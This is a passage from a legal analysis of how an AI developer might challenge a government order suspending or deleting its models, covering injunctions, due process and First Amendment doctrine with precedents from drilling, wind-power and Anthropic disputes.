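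A developer that cannot wait for a final judgment will normally ask for a preliminary injunction. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) requires a plaintiff to show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Courts use nearly the same factors for a stay, which suspends the agency's order directly. When the government is the defendant, they consider the last two together.

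Lost revenue is usually not irreparable harm, because money can replace it. But plaintiffs cannot recover damages from the federal government under the APA, so courts in the Ninth Circuit treat unrecoverable business losses as irreparable. The D.C. Circuit set a stricter rule in *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), under which recoverable losses count only if they threaten the existence of the business. Judges in that circuit have disagreed about how much it matters that a loss is unrecoverable. Legion, which called its harm "existential" according to The Next Web, could more easily argue that its survival was at risk than Anthropic, which still had other models to sell.

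Anthropic's better evidence of irreparable harm would have been the loss of customers to rivals, since customers who rebuild their software around another company's model may not return. It would have had to be careful about also claiming that the government had taken its property, because the government would argue that the harm is not irreparable if a court can award compensation for the shutdown later.

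The supply-chain dispute shows how a court may weigh the remaining factors. Anthropic challenged two parallel designations under different statutes in different courts. It won a preliminary injunction in California, but on April 8, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Reddy, Talati and Andrews (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by D.C. Circuit* that the two decisions were in tension.

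The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they gave that harm little weight. According to MeriTalk, they balanced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict.

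The court denied the stay but agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on May 19. Anthropic lost by two votes to one on September 25 (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Even on this accelerated schedule, the company waited more than five months for a ruling after the court denied the stay. After a wait that long, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been well on their way to becoming obsolete.

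A developer challenging a shutdown is asking to serve its own customers, which gives it an advantage over Anthropic in April, when the company was trying to make the military keep a supplier it did not want. But the government will claim a more direct danger, and judges are reluctant to reject such claims. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court let the Navy keep training with sonar that could injure whales because it thought an untrained fleet was the greater risk.

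Much would then depend on whether the judge asked to see evidence of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler of Commerce's export bureau told Congress about the government's own evaluation of Anthropic's models and, according to S&P Global, said that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. The judge could ask for that evaluation, in private if it is classified, and compare it with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same things. If only part of the danger is proven, the judge could suspend only part of the order, for example by letting the developer's own staff back in to work on the fault.

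### The drilling moratorium

Oil and wind companies have persuaded judges to lift shutdowns that the government had justified by citing danger to the public. Those companies could challenge the shutdowns under the Administrative Procedure Act. An AI developer can do the same only if the order against it rests on something other than the export-control statute.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar stopped new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued along with other service companies. They didn't need drilling permits themselves but depended on firms that did, much as Legion depended on Anthropic.

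In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman of the federal court in New Orleans blocked the moratorium on June 22. He accepted that the spill was a disaster, but he found no reason in the record to conclude from one rig's failure that every deepwater rig was an imminent danger, and no explanation of why the line was at 500 feet. He was also troubled by a safety report that Salazar had relied on. Its summary implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but several of them had publicly said they had not. The department's inspector general later traced the misleading passage to late editing at the White House.

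The appeals court refused the government's request to suspend Feldman's injunction, partly because the government could not show that anyone was about to start drilling. Oil companies were reluctant to restart expensive work that Salazar had already said he would try to stop again.

On July 12, Salazar withdrew the first order and issued a second one, which was to run until November 30 and covered largely the same rigs. He defined them by their type of blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal a runaway well, and dropped the depth limit. He also gave much fuller reasons, including the industry's poor ability to contain a deepwater blowout and the existing spill's use of the available clean-up equipment. He lifted the second order early, on October 12. By then the appeals court had dismissed the government's appeal over the first order as moot.

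Feldman held the department in contempt for what he saw as defiance of his injunction and ordered it to pay the companies' legal fees. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because the injunction barred Salazar from enforcing the May order but not from issuing a new one. Permits remained slow after the moratorium ended, and in February 2011 Feldman gave the department 30 days to act on five applications.

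The lawsuit therefore got the companies better reasons and a more carefully drawn order, but hardly any drilling. An AI developer could expect a similar result if a judge struck down a badly explained shutdown. Officials who still believed in the danger would write a better explanation, and the model could remain offline throughout. A halt on all frontier models because one had failed would face the same objection as Salazar's first order. The Anthropic letter was less vulnerable to that objection because it concerned the models in which someone had found a fault.

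### The wind projects

The Trump administration's campaign against wind power produced a longer series of rulings, many of them about national security. In April 2025 the Interior Department stopped construction of Empire Wind, off New York. It lifted the order a month later after negotiations with the state, and no court ruled on it.

In August the Interior Department stopped Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. Its letter cited national security concerns without explaining them, and government lawyers later offered further reasons in court. The developers were losing more than $2 million a day and risked losing access to a specialised construction ship. On September 22, Judge Royce Lamberth in Washington let work resume. He wanted facts that the department had relied on when it issued the order, and the department had not provided any.

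In December the department tried again with stronger evidence. It suspended five offshore wind projects for 90 days, including Revolution Wind and Empire Wind, citing classified Defense Department findings that turbines could interfere with radar. All five developers sued, and each had an injunction by February 2, 2026.

The judges took the security claim seriously and examined the classified material in private, but they wanted to know how it justified stopping construction. Lamberth concluded that the new information did not adequately explain a complete halt. In Virginia, Judge Jamar Walker noted that the government's concern was mainly about turbines in operation, which was a poor reason to stop construction. In Massachusetts, the government had let Vineyard Wind's finished turbines keep running while it stopped work on the rest, which Judge Brian Murphy found irrational.

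AI companies could use this reasoning against an order that does not match the danger behind it. If officials are worried that foreign hackers will misuse a model, a judge might ask why they have also stopped the developer from studying it. In some cases the government would have a good answer, because a model that can write attack code can do so as soon as someone gets access, whereas a wind farm under construction does not interfere with radar.

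On land, the Defense Department used a less visible method. It reviews tall structures for risks to military operations, and from August 2025 it gradually stopped processing wind projects. Officials first stopped signing agreements that developers had already negotiated, then stopped sending out drafts, and by April 2026 had cancelled the negotiations. A May 7 memo gave the "evolving global threat-picture" as the reason but did not elaborate. After the industry sued, a senior official gave a detailed explanation, saying that turbines can hide small drones from radar and that cheap drones had become far more dangerous.

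On August 6, 2026, Judge Immergut suspended the freeze nationwide in *Renewable Northwest v. Hegseth*. The government had argued that there was no final action to review because officials were still rethinking their methods. She answered that they had already decided to stop work in the meantime. She did not need to decide whether the drone threat was real, because the department had missed deadlines that its own regulations and Congress had set for these reviews. The department objected that negotiations had almost always run past the 90-day limit, and that it had taken an average of 512 days to go from creating a negotiating team to a first draft agreement. Immergut replied that practical constraints did not excuse breaking the law.

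The deadlines also helped her address the question of deference. The developers asked only that the department return to its usual security reviews, in which it could still object to any project it thought dangerous, so she saw national security interests on both sides. She counted the companies' estimated losses of about $2 billion as irreparable because the companies could not recover damages.

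Immergut seems to have expected delays, and she ordered the department to report every 30 days on whether projects were moving again at each of five stages of review. A developer whose model Commerce had shut down could not easily ask for a similar order, because Congress has never told Commerce how to review an AI model or how long the review may take.

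## What notice and hearing the developer is owed

Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's hearing requirements, so a developer shut down under those controls has to rely on the Constitution for a chance to answer the government's case. Under the Fifth Amendment, a judge first asks whether the government has deprived the developer of liberty or property. If it has, the judge asks what notice and hearing the developer should have had, and when.

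### What the developer stands to lose

American developers do not generally need a licence to train or run a model. The government could argue that a shutdown order therefore takes away no right from a developer without a licence, because the developer was only doing something that nobody had restricted yet. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court said that a company's assets are property but that the activity of doing business is not. For orders about foreign customers, the government could also cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, which held that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

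Companies can still challenge trade measures despite that precedent. The U.S. Court of International Trade (2026) temporarily blocked measures that customs officials had imposed on the company ICON EV while investigating it. ICON had complained that it received no notice and no meaningful chance to be heard.

The developer would argue that a shutdown order affects its property. It has servers and contracts, and any weights it keeps confidential are probably trade secrets, which state law treats as property. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a court had attached a man's house as security for a lawsuit against him. He could still live there but would have had trouble selling or mortgaging it. The Supreme Court held that even a partial or temporary impairment of property calls for due process, so an order that leaves the weights intact but stops the developer from using them should also require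 it.

The best reply to the point about licences comes from a dispute over wind farms. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, to give up projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace, as the National Law Review recounts. Ralls had not sought advance approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that screens foreign takeovers. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had full ownership under state law once it bought the projects, and that the federal government could not weaken that ownership by announcing beforehand that it might intervene. A developer that never asked for permission because no law required it to is in at least as good a position.

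An order not to train the next model is harder to challenge than an order to shut down an existing one. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) doubt that courts would recognise an interest in a model that does not exist yet, although they think money already spent on its design could support such an interest.

A developer may also have a liberty interest in its reputation if the government damages its name and takes away a legal right at the same time. Anthropic won on this ground in its dispute over the supply-chain label, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Judge Rita Lin found that officials had branded the company an "adversary" and removed its right to be considered for federal work. She did not decide whether it had also lost property. An order that describes only a dangerous fault in a model is less damaging to the developer's name, so most developers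 would do better to rely on a property interest.

A licensing law would give developers a clearer right but would also let Congress limit it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. But in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), it held that a state university owed no hearing to a teacher whose one-year contract it did not renew, because he had no right to renewal. Mark and Scher suggest that lawmakers let AI licences lapse unless developers renew them in time. Refusing a renewal would then be easier to defend. But the developer would still own the weights after its licence ran out, so an order to delete them would need its own hearing.

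### Weighing a suspension and a deletion

The usual test for how much process the government owes comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
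- the government's own interest, including the burden that extra safeguards would impose

Eldridge lost. Officials relied mainly on doctors' reports, which he could answer in writing, and they would have repaid him in full if he had won a later hearing.

A judge would take seriously the developer's losses from a ten-day suspension of public access, but would also note that the developer could switch the model back on.

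The risk of a mistake is considerable, because officials can misunderstand how a model works. In the California case, a Defense Department memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained that a model does not change once it is installed on the department's systems, and that the company cannot access it there. The government had no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on that risk. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the error if the department had consulted it first. A developer accused of releasing a model with a dangerous jailbreak might likewise be able to repeat the test that revealed it within hours and report the results.

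The government's interest depends on what could happen during the delay. Asking for a written reply by the next day takes officials almost no effort, but a day may be too long if attackers are already using the model. For a ten-day suspension, a judge would probably accept a quick exchange of letters beforehand. If officials could show they had no time for one, a hearing within the first few days would probably be enough.

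An order to delete the weights immediately differs from a suspension because no later hearing can undo a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-day exchange beforehand would show that one order in ten was wrong, and that a wrongful suspension costs the developer $30 million while a wrongful deletion costs $1 billion. The exchange would then save an average of $3 million per suspension order and $100 million per deletion order. Judges do not calculate like this, but their reasoning is the same. The developer is owed more process before an order takes effect when a later hearing could repair less of the loss.

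The government also has less need to hurry, because it can suspend the model first. Once the service is off and the weights are sealed offline, waiting two weeks to delete them should add little danger. Officials might still be able to justify deleting the weights immediately if hackers had already entered the storage system, or if the developer had kept running the model in secret. Even then, a judge would want to know why officials could not move the files to a safer place.

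The government's best argument for deleting without warning is that weights are easy to copy, so a developer with advance notice could hide a set. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the government should have given a homeowner in Hawaii notice and a hearing before seizing his house, partly because a house, unlike weights, can't be moved out of reach. But this risk is a better reason for an unannounced freeze, with inspectors on site, than for unannounced deletion. A developer willing to cheat may have made its copy long before the order arrives.

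### When officials may act first

The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act in an emergency before holding a hearing. The oldest leading case is also the most useful to a government that wants to delete a model's weights. In 1906 health inspectors in Chicago demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold-storage warehouse because they believed the meat had rotted. When the company refused, the inspectors stopped goods from entering or leaving the building. A city ordinance allowed them to seize and destroy bad food immediately.

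In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city did not have to offer a hearing before destroying food its inspectors considered unfit to eat. The company pointed out that frozen poultry would keep while a judge considered the matter, but the Court let lawmakers decide whether to require a hearing first. The owner could get a hearing afterward by suing the inspectors for damages, and the inspectors would then have to prove in court that the food was bad.

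A developer that offers to seal its weights would be objecting much as the warehouse did. The ruling suggests the developer could lose, but there are good reasons to doubt a modern court would go so far. In 1908 the later lawsuit was a real safeguard because inspectors who destroyed sound food could have to pay for it themselves. Officials now have immunity from many such claims. A warehouse could also buy more poultry, but a developer that retrained would get a different model.

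In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a hearing after seizure was enough, even though nobody was in physical danger. Federal officials had seized a vitamin supplement eleven times over a few months in 1948 because they thought its sales booklet misled buyers. They needed only probable cause, a reasonable basis for the accusation, and the seller could then contest the accusation in court before the government permanently confiscated the goods.

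*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a law that required inspectors to order mining to stop at once if they found an immediate danger to the public or a threat of serious environmental harm. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The closure would lapse after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine. The law also defined the dangers precisely enough to limit inspectors' discretion. An AI statute could use similar deadlines, and the bills introduced in July 2026 contain their own timetables.

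How long the government can make a developer wait for a hearing and a decision depends partly on who has checked the accusation. In January 1987, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, suspended James Mallen, an Iowa bank president, about six weeks after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law gave the agency 30 days to hold a hearing once he requested one, and another 60 days to decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted this 90-day limit after considering how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the agency needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The grand jury's charge made a baseless suspension less likely.

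John Barchi, who trained racehorses in New York, had a shorter suspension but won his case. A test found a drug in one of his horses, and about two weeks after the race the state suspended him for 15 days without a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the test justified suspending him before a hearing. But it held the procedure unconstitutional because the law set no deadline for a hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterwards to reach a decision, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

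A developer facing a ten-day shutdown is in much the same position as Barchi. To give it a useful hearing, the agency would have to start preparing one when it issued the order. A longer shutdown would give the agency more time, especially if outside technical experts had confirmed the danger, much as the grand jury had supported the charge against Mallen. Without that confirmation, a 90-day wait would be hard to defend for a product that may be outdated within a year.

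### Evidence the government keeps secret

*Ralls* is the leading case on what an agency must disclose when it says it cannot explain a shutdown without revealing intelligence. The court held that the government had to tell the company what action it was considering, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president decided, but could withhold classified material. This was a change from earlier reviews. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted at the time that the government had typically shared none of its information in them, classified or not.

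According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the appeals court returned the case to the lower court so that Ralls could see and answer the unclassified evidence. The judges could not review the president's conclusion that Ralls's purchase of the wind farms threatened national security. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls did not get the wind farms back.

The same disclosure could be more useful to an AI developer. Much of the evidence that a model is dangerous consists of prompts and the model's answers, which the developer can reproduce. The government may need to withhold only who discovered the fault or which foreign group has tried to exploit it.

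A judge may examine evidence in private even if the government says all of it is classified. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling against the Chinese drone maker DJI, which the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company. The department had given no public rationale for the decision, as Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* adds that a judge was to examine the classified evidence for the first time while DJI stayed on the list.

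After *Ralls*, CFIUS began sending companies what lawyers call due process letters, which describe its concerns and, where possible, the unclassified information behind them. A court first tested the letters in a case about Jupiter Systems, a California company whose video display equipment is used by American defence and intelligence agencies. The Chinese group Suirui bought Jupiter in 2020 without notifying CFIUS, which opened a review in 2024. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell the company within 120 days. CFIUS extended the deadline, but Suirui still did not sell.

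The Justice Department sued in February 2026, which was the first time it had asked a court to enforce such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Suirui and Jupiter responded that CFIUS had sent only a summary of its evidence. The department replied that the trial court could not consider this argument because the statute sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

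On May 26 Judge Amir Ali ruled that the companies could raise the defence, but he thought it would probably fail. He found that CFIUS's letters had disclosed its concerns and unclassified evidence, and that the companies had been able to respond. He then appointed an outside receiver to run Jupiter under the court's supervision. As Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) explains, Ali required more than the government's word that waiting would cause irreparable harm. He did not require proof that Suirui had misused Jupiter's technology, because Suirui's control of Jupiter was itself a risk. Suirui and Jupiter appealed.

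If the government sued to enforce a shutdown order, a developer that had disobeyed the order could therefore argue that it never had a fair hearing. The developer would risk penalties by waiting for that lawsuit, and the defence would be weak if officials had already spent months exchanging evidence with it. The receivership also suggests that a court-appointed custodian could hold the weights while the case continues, instead of the developer deleting them. That could still ruin the owner. In June the receiver reported that Jupiter, whose finances were already precarious, would run out of cash by mid-July.

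### An unexplained order on a Friday evening

Suppose an official orders a developer, late on a Friday, to cut off a model immediately. The order says the model threatens national security but gives no facts, much like Commerce's June letter to Anthropic.

The developer would rely on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on August 18, 2026. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on the same list as DJI. Lin read the decision to mean that, before the government labels a company a security risk, it must notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow at least a written reply. It can skip these steps only by showing a particular need for urgency, and a general reference to national security is not enough. Applying this rule to Anthropic, Lin noted that the government had filed its entire record in public,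 so a need for secrecy could not explain the lack of notice. The developer in the Friday case could add that officials had known about the fault for several days and so had time to ask it for a response.

The government would answer that a shutdown is more urgent than a label. A model that helps people break into computers can do a lot of harm over a weekend, and under the poultry and mining cases, officials may stop a danger before they hold a hearing. The government might also argue that a warning would prompt hostile users to collect as many answers as possible before the cut-off. Courts accept similar reasoning when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group could otherwise move it. But this argument is less convincing for a hosted model, because officials can warn the developer without alerting its users.

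The government can also cite its win in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Judge Gregory Katsas rejected the company's due process claim over the parallel designation. He wrote that the department had promptly told Anthropic its decision and reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest the decision. The statute behind that designation normally requires notice first. Officials may delay notice for an urgent national security interest, but must then give it as soon as practicable.

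This ruling helps officials who act first and explain themselves soon afterwards, but it gives much less support to a Friday order that still has no stated reasons a week later. The ruling also may not stand. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

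Talks between officials and the developer after the order may not be an adequate hearing, though officials might say they were. Talks can resolve a dispute, as they did in June, but an official who has shown no evidence and faces no deadline can wait for the company to give in. Commerce's export regulations also provide for an appeal to an under secretary, who has to decide only within a "reasonable time" and can leave the order in force meanwhile. Under *Barchi*, that appeal is a doubtful substitute for a prompt hearing. If the Commerce Secretary had signed the order himself, the appeal would also go to his own subordinate.

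A court would probably uphold the Friday order for its first weekend if officials could later point to a specific danger they had only just discovered. The order would become harder to defend with each day they gave no reasons, and by the second week the developer would have a strong claim. An order to delete the weights that night would probably be unconstitutional from the start, unless the government could show that even a sealed copy was too dangerous to keep.

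A judge who found that the developer had been denied a fair hearing could lift the suspension until the agency held one, or could keep the model offline until the hearing and give officials a few days to produce their evidence. Many judges would choose the second option if the danger might be real.

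## When a shutdown order restrains or punishes speech

Even if a developer gets a full hearing, the First Amendment may bar the government from keeping its model offline. The developer can argue that the order restrains speech, which requires persuading a judge that some part of the model, or of what people do with it, is speech. It can also argue that the government issued the order to punish the company for something it said. This second claim does not depend on whether the model is speech, because the protected speech is the company's own public statements.

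### What in a model might be speech

Source code has the strongest protection. In the 1990s the government controlled encryption software as if it were a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish Snuffle, a program he had written. Mark and Scher recount his complaint that he could not teach his own algorithm or present it at conferences. A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed 2–1 in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for scrambling messages. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. Courts may therefore treat *Bernstein* as persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

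The Sixth Circuit set a precedent in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But that protection can be weak. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it, because the order was aimed at what the program did when run. A shutdown order would stop a developer from running its source code, but would rarely stop it from publishing the code.

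Weights are harder to call speech, because nobody writes them or can read them as a programmer reads code. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the June letter to Anthropic, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights, since they mostly serve to make a computer do something.

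The best support for treating model weights as speech predates the models. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), the law professor Jane Bambauer argued that the First Amendment applies whenever the government restricts information because of what people could learn from it. On that view, officials who banned a set of weights because users could learn to make a pathogen would have to justify the ban, even if the weights look like meaningless numbers. *Corley* also supports protection, because the judges remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be as protected as one in English. Weights differ from such a novel, though, because a training program sets them rather than a writer.

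A developer that publishes its model's weights probably has a better claim that they are speech than one that keeps them secret, because researchers download open weights to study how models work. Secret weights communicate nothing, so a developer ordered to delete them would do better to base its speech claim on the model's answers.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised the question of whether those answers are speech. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused because she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify.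 She did let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Scholars had already disagreed about whether the Constitution protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, because people use the output to learn and to compose their own speech. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer does not know or choose what its model will tell a user, so no person is expressing anything. Mark and Scher take the middle position that the law protects text a person makes with a model, as it protects text made with any other tool, but gives the model no rights.

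The closest appellate ruling since *Garcia*, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), concerns social media. The Ninth Circuit declined to assume that an algorithm choosing posts for a user's feed is expressive, and said that depends on the facts. An AI developer could offer stronger evidence of expression than most platforms can. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow particular values, and could argue that some of Claude's refusals and judgments are Anthropic's own editorial choices. The argument is weaker for software that Claude writes on request.

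Users have the most straightforward claim, since it doesn't depend on whether the model's output is anyone's speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' First Amendment rights, not those of the foreign senders. An American who uses a model to research medicine or politics could make a similar argument against a shutdown.

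That right has limits. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but let the government refuse him a visa. The Court confirmed in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Legion LegalTech's Canadian developers would have had to rely on Legion's rights.

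Export law already protects some access to information. Harvard Law Review describes two provisions as codifying First Amendment values: the statutory protection for informational materials that Legion invoked, and an exception in the export regulations for software already released to the public. The software exception would fit downloadable weights well, but Fable 5 less so, because the public could use the model without ever having the software itself.

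### Forbidding speech in advance

A prior restraint is an order forbidding speech before it happens, and courts presume it unconstitutional. The rule comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a case about a newspaper that Minnesota closed as a public nuisance. Jay Near's *Saturday Press* had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, often in antisemitic terms. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the state could punish libels after publication but could not stop future issues. It left an exception for extreme cases, such as publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. The nonprofits suing five AI developers in San Francisco also rely on public nuisance, so *Near* would be an obvious defence if a judge thought a model's output was speech.

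The Supreme Court considered the exception in the Pentagon Papers case. In June 1971 the government obtained court orders stopping the *New York Times* and later the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Court lifted the orders by six votes to three, 17 days after the first article appeared. Lawyers now quote the standard from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which allows a restraint only if disclosure will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice Thurgood Marshall relied on the narrower point that Congress had considered giving the president power to stop such publications and had declined.

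In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded Judge Robert Warren in Wisconsin that it had met the standard. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive* planned to print his account. Warren blocked the article. Unlike in 1971, the government had a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, that expressly allowed it to seek an injunction. Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

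The *Progressive* case is the closest match for an order that forbids a developer to publish weights or research. It helps the government because Warren accepted that technical information can be dangerous enough to suppress, and published weights are even harder to recall than a magazine. But the injunction was useless once somebody else had the same information. A developer could use comparisons like Anthropic's tests of weaker models to argue that an order against it would be useless for the same reason.

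Mark and Scher would treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by meeting Stewart's standard. Many warnings about AI concern models that do not exist yet, so those dangers are hard to describe as immediate.

The rule against prior restraints may not apply to an order to delete weights as a penalty. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the government confiscated and destroyed the stock of a chain of adult bookshops after convicting its owner of selling a few obscene items. Most of the stock was legal, but the Supreme Court held that the confiscation punished past crimes and left the owner free to sell other books. A government that deleted weights because a developer had broken a valid safety law would make the same argument.

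### What a licensing scheme would need

Congress could require every developer to get approval before releasing a model. A scheme of this kind is also a prior restraint if the things it covers are speech, but courts have allowed some licensing with safeguards. The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure gave film-makers too little protection. It required that:

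- the censor must go to court to suppress a film, and must prove there that the film is unprotected
- the censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period before a judge becomes involved
- the court must reach a final decision promptly

The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion applied these requirements to export licences for encryption code. The panel objected that officials could delay some applications indefinitely and had to decide appeals only within a "reasonable time", and that applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The appeals rule still uses the phrase "reasonable time", and Congress has kept export controls outside the usual route to judicial review. If weights or outputs are speech, an export-licence requirement like Lutnick's has much the same defects.

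A law written for AI could set deadlines and provide for a quick court hearing. The burden of proof would be harder to fix. The approval schemes that Mark and Scher describe, modelled partly on drug licensing, require the developer to show that its model is safe, whereas *Freedman* would require the agency to show that the model is dangerous. Mark and Scher expect courts to uphold approval schemes because the schemes include procedural safeguards, but this seems optimistic for a scheme that puts the burden on the speaker.

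The government's better answer is that *Freedman* does not apply to every licence. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring the park district to go to court whenever it refused a permit. Officials did not consider what people planned to say, and the rule gave them reasonably specific grounds for refusal. An AI agency would be more like the park district if it tested only whether a model could break into computers, but more like the film censors in *Freedman* if it reviewed the model's answers about politics.

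### How strictly the court reviews the order

Outside the prior-restraint cases, judges usually first ask whether the government restricted speech because of its content. If it did, they apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means that would work. If it restricted speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important purpose and forbids burdening substantially more speech than necessary. An order that does not concern speech at all raises no First Amendment question.

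The intermediate test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because Congress had banned destroying the cards, whatever message that conveyed, to keep the draft running smoothly.

In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court applied no First Amendment scrutiny to New York's attempt to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The owner objected that the closure would stop him selling books, but the Court held that the state was responding to the prostitution, which expressed nothing. Two concurring justices added that the owner would have had a First Amendment claim if officials had used the nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop whose books they disliked.

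In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it barred from American app stores and hosting services. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny, the middle standard. It found the law content-neutral because the law addressed China's possible access to data on 170 million American users. Congress had also worried that China might manipulate what users saw, which is a concern about content, but the Court thought Congress would have passed the law because of the data concern alone. It also deferred to the government's predictions about what China might do. TikTok's separate claim that the law took its property had failed in the lower court.

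The government would cite *TikTok* in defence of almost any AI shutdown, and the ruling shows that a law shutting down a whole service can survive intermediate scrutiny. The case differs from an AI shutdown order, though, because Congress had passed a specific law after years of negotiation with ByteDance, which could keep the app running by selling it. China's access to data was also a risk whatever people watched, so the government could not easily remove it by blocking some videos.

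The outcome for the June letter would probably differ under each standard. Under *Arcara*, Lutnick would win on the speech claim without having to justify the order, because he was dealing with a hacking tool. Under strict scrutiny he would probably lose, since Anthropic's later filter showed that less restrictive measures could work, and the order cut off people who were drafting contracts or learning French. The result under intermediate scrutiny is harder to predict. A judge who followed *TikTok* closely would defer to the government's view of the danger, but might still ask why a fault in how the model handled hacking requests justified suspending all its other uses.

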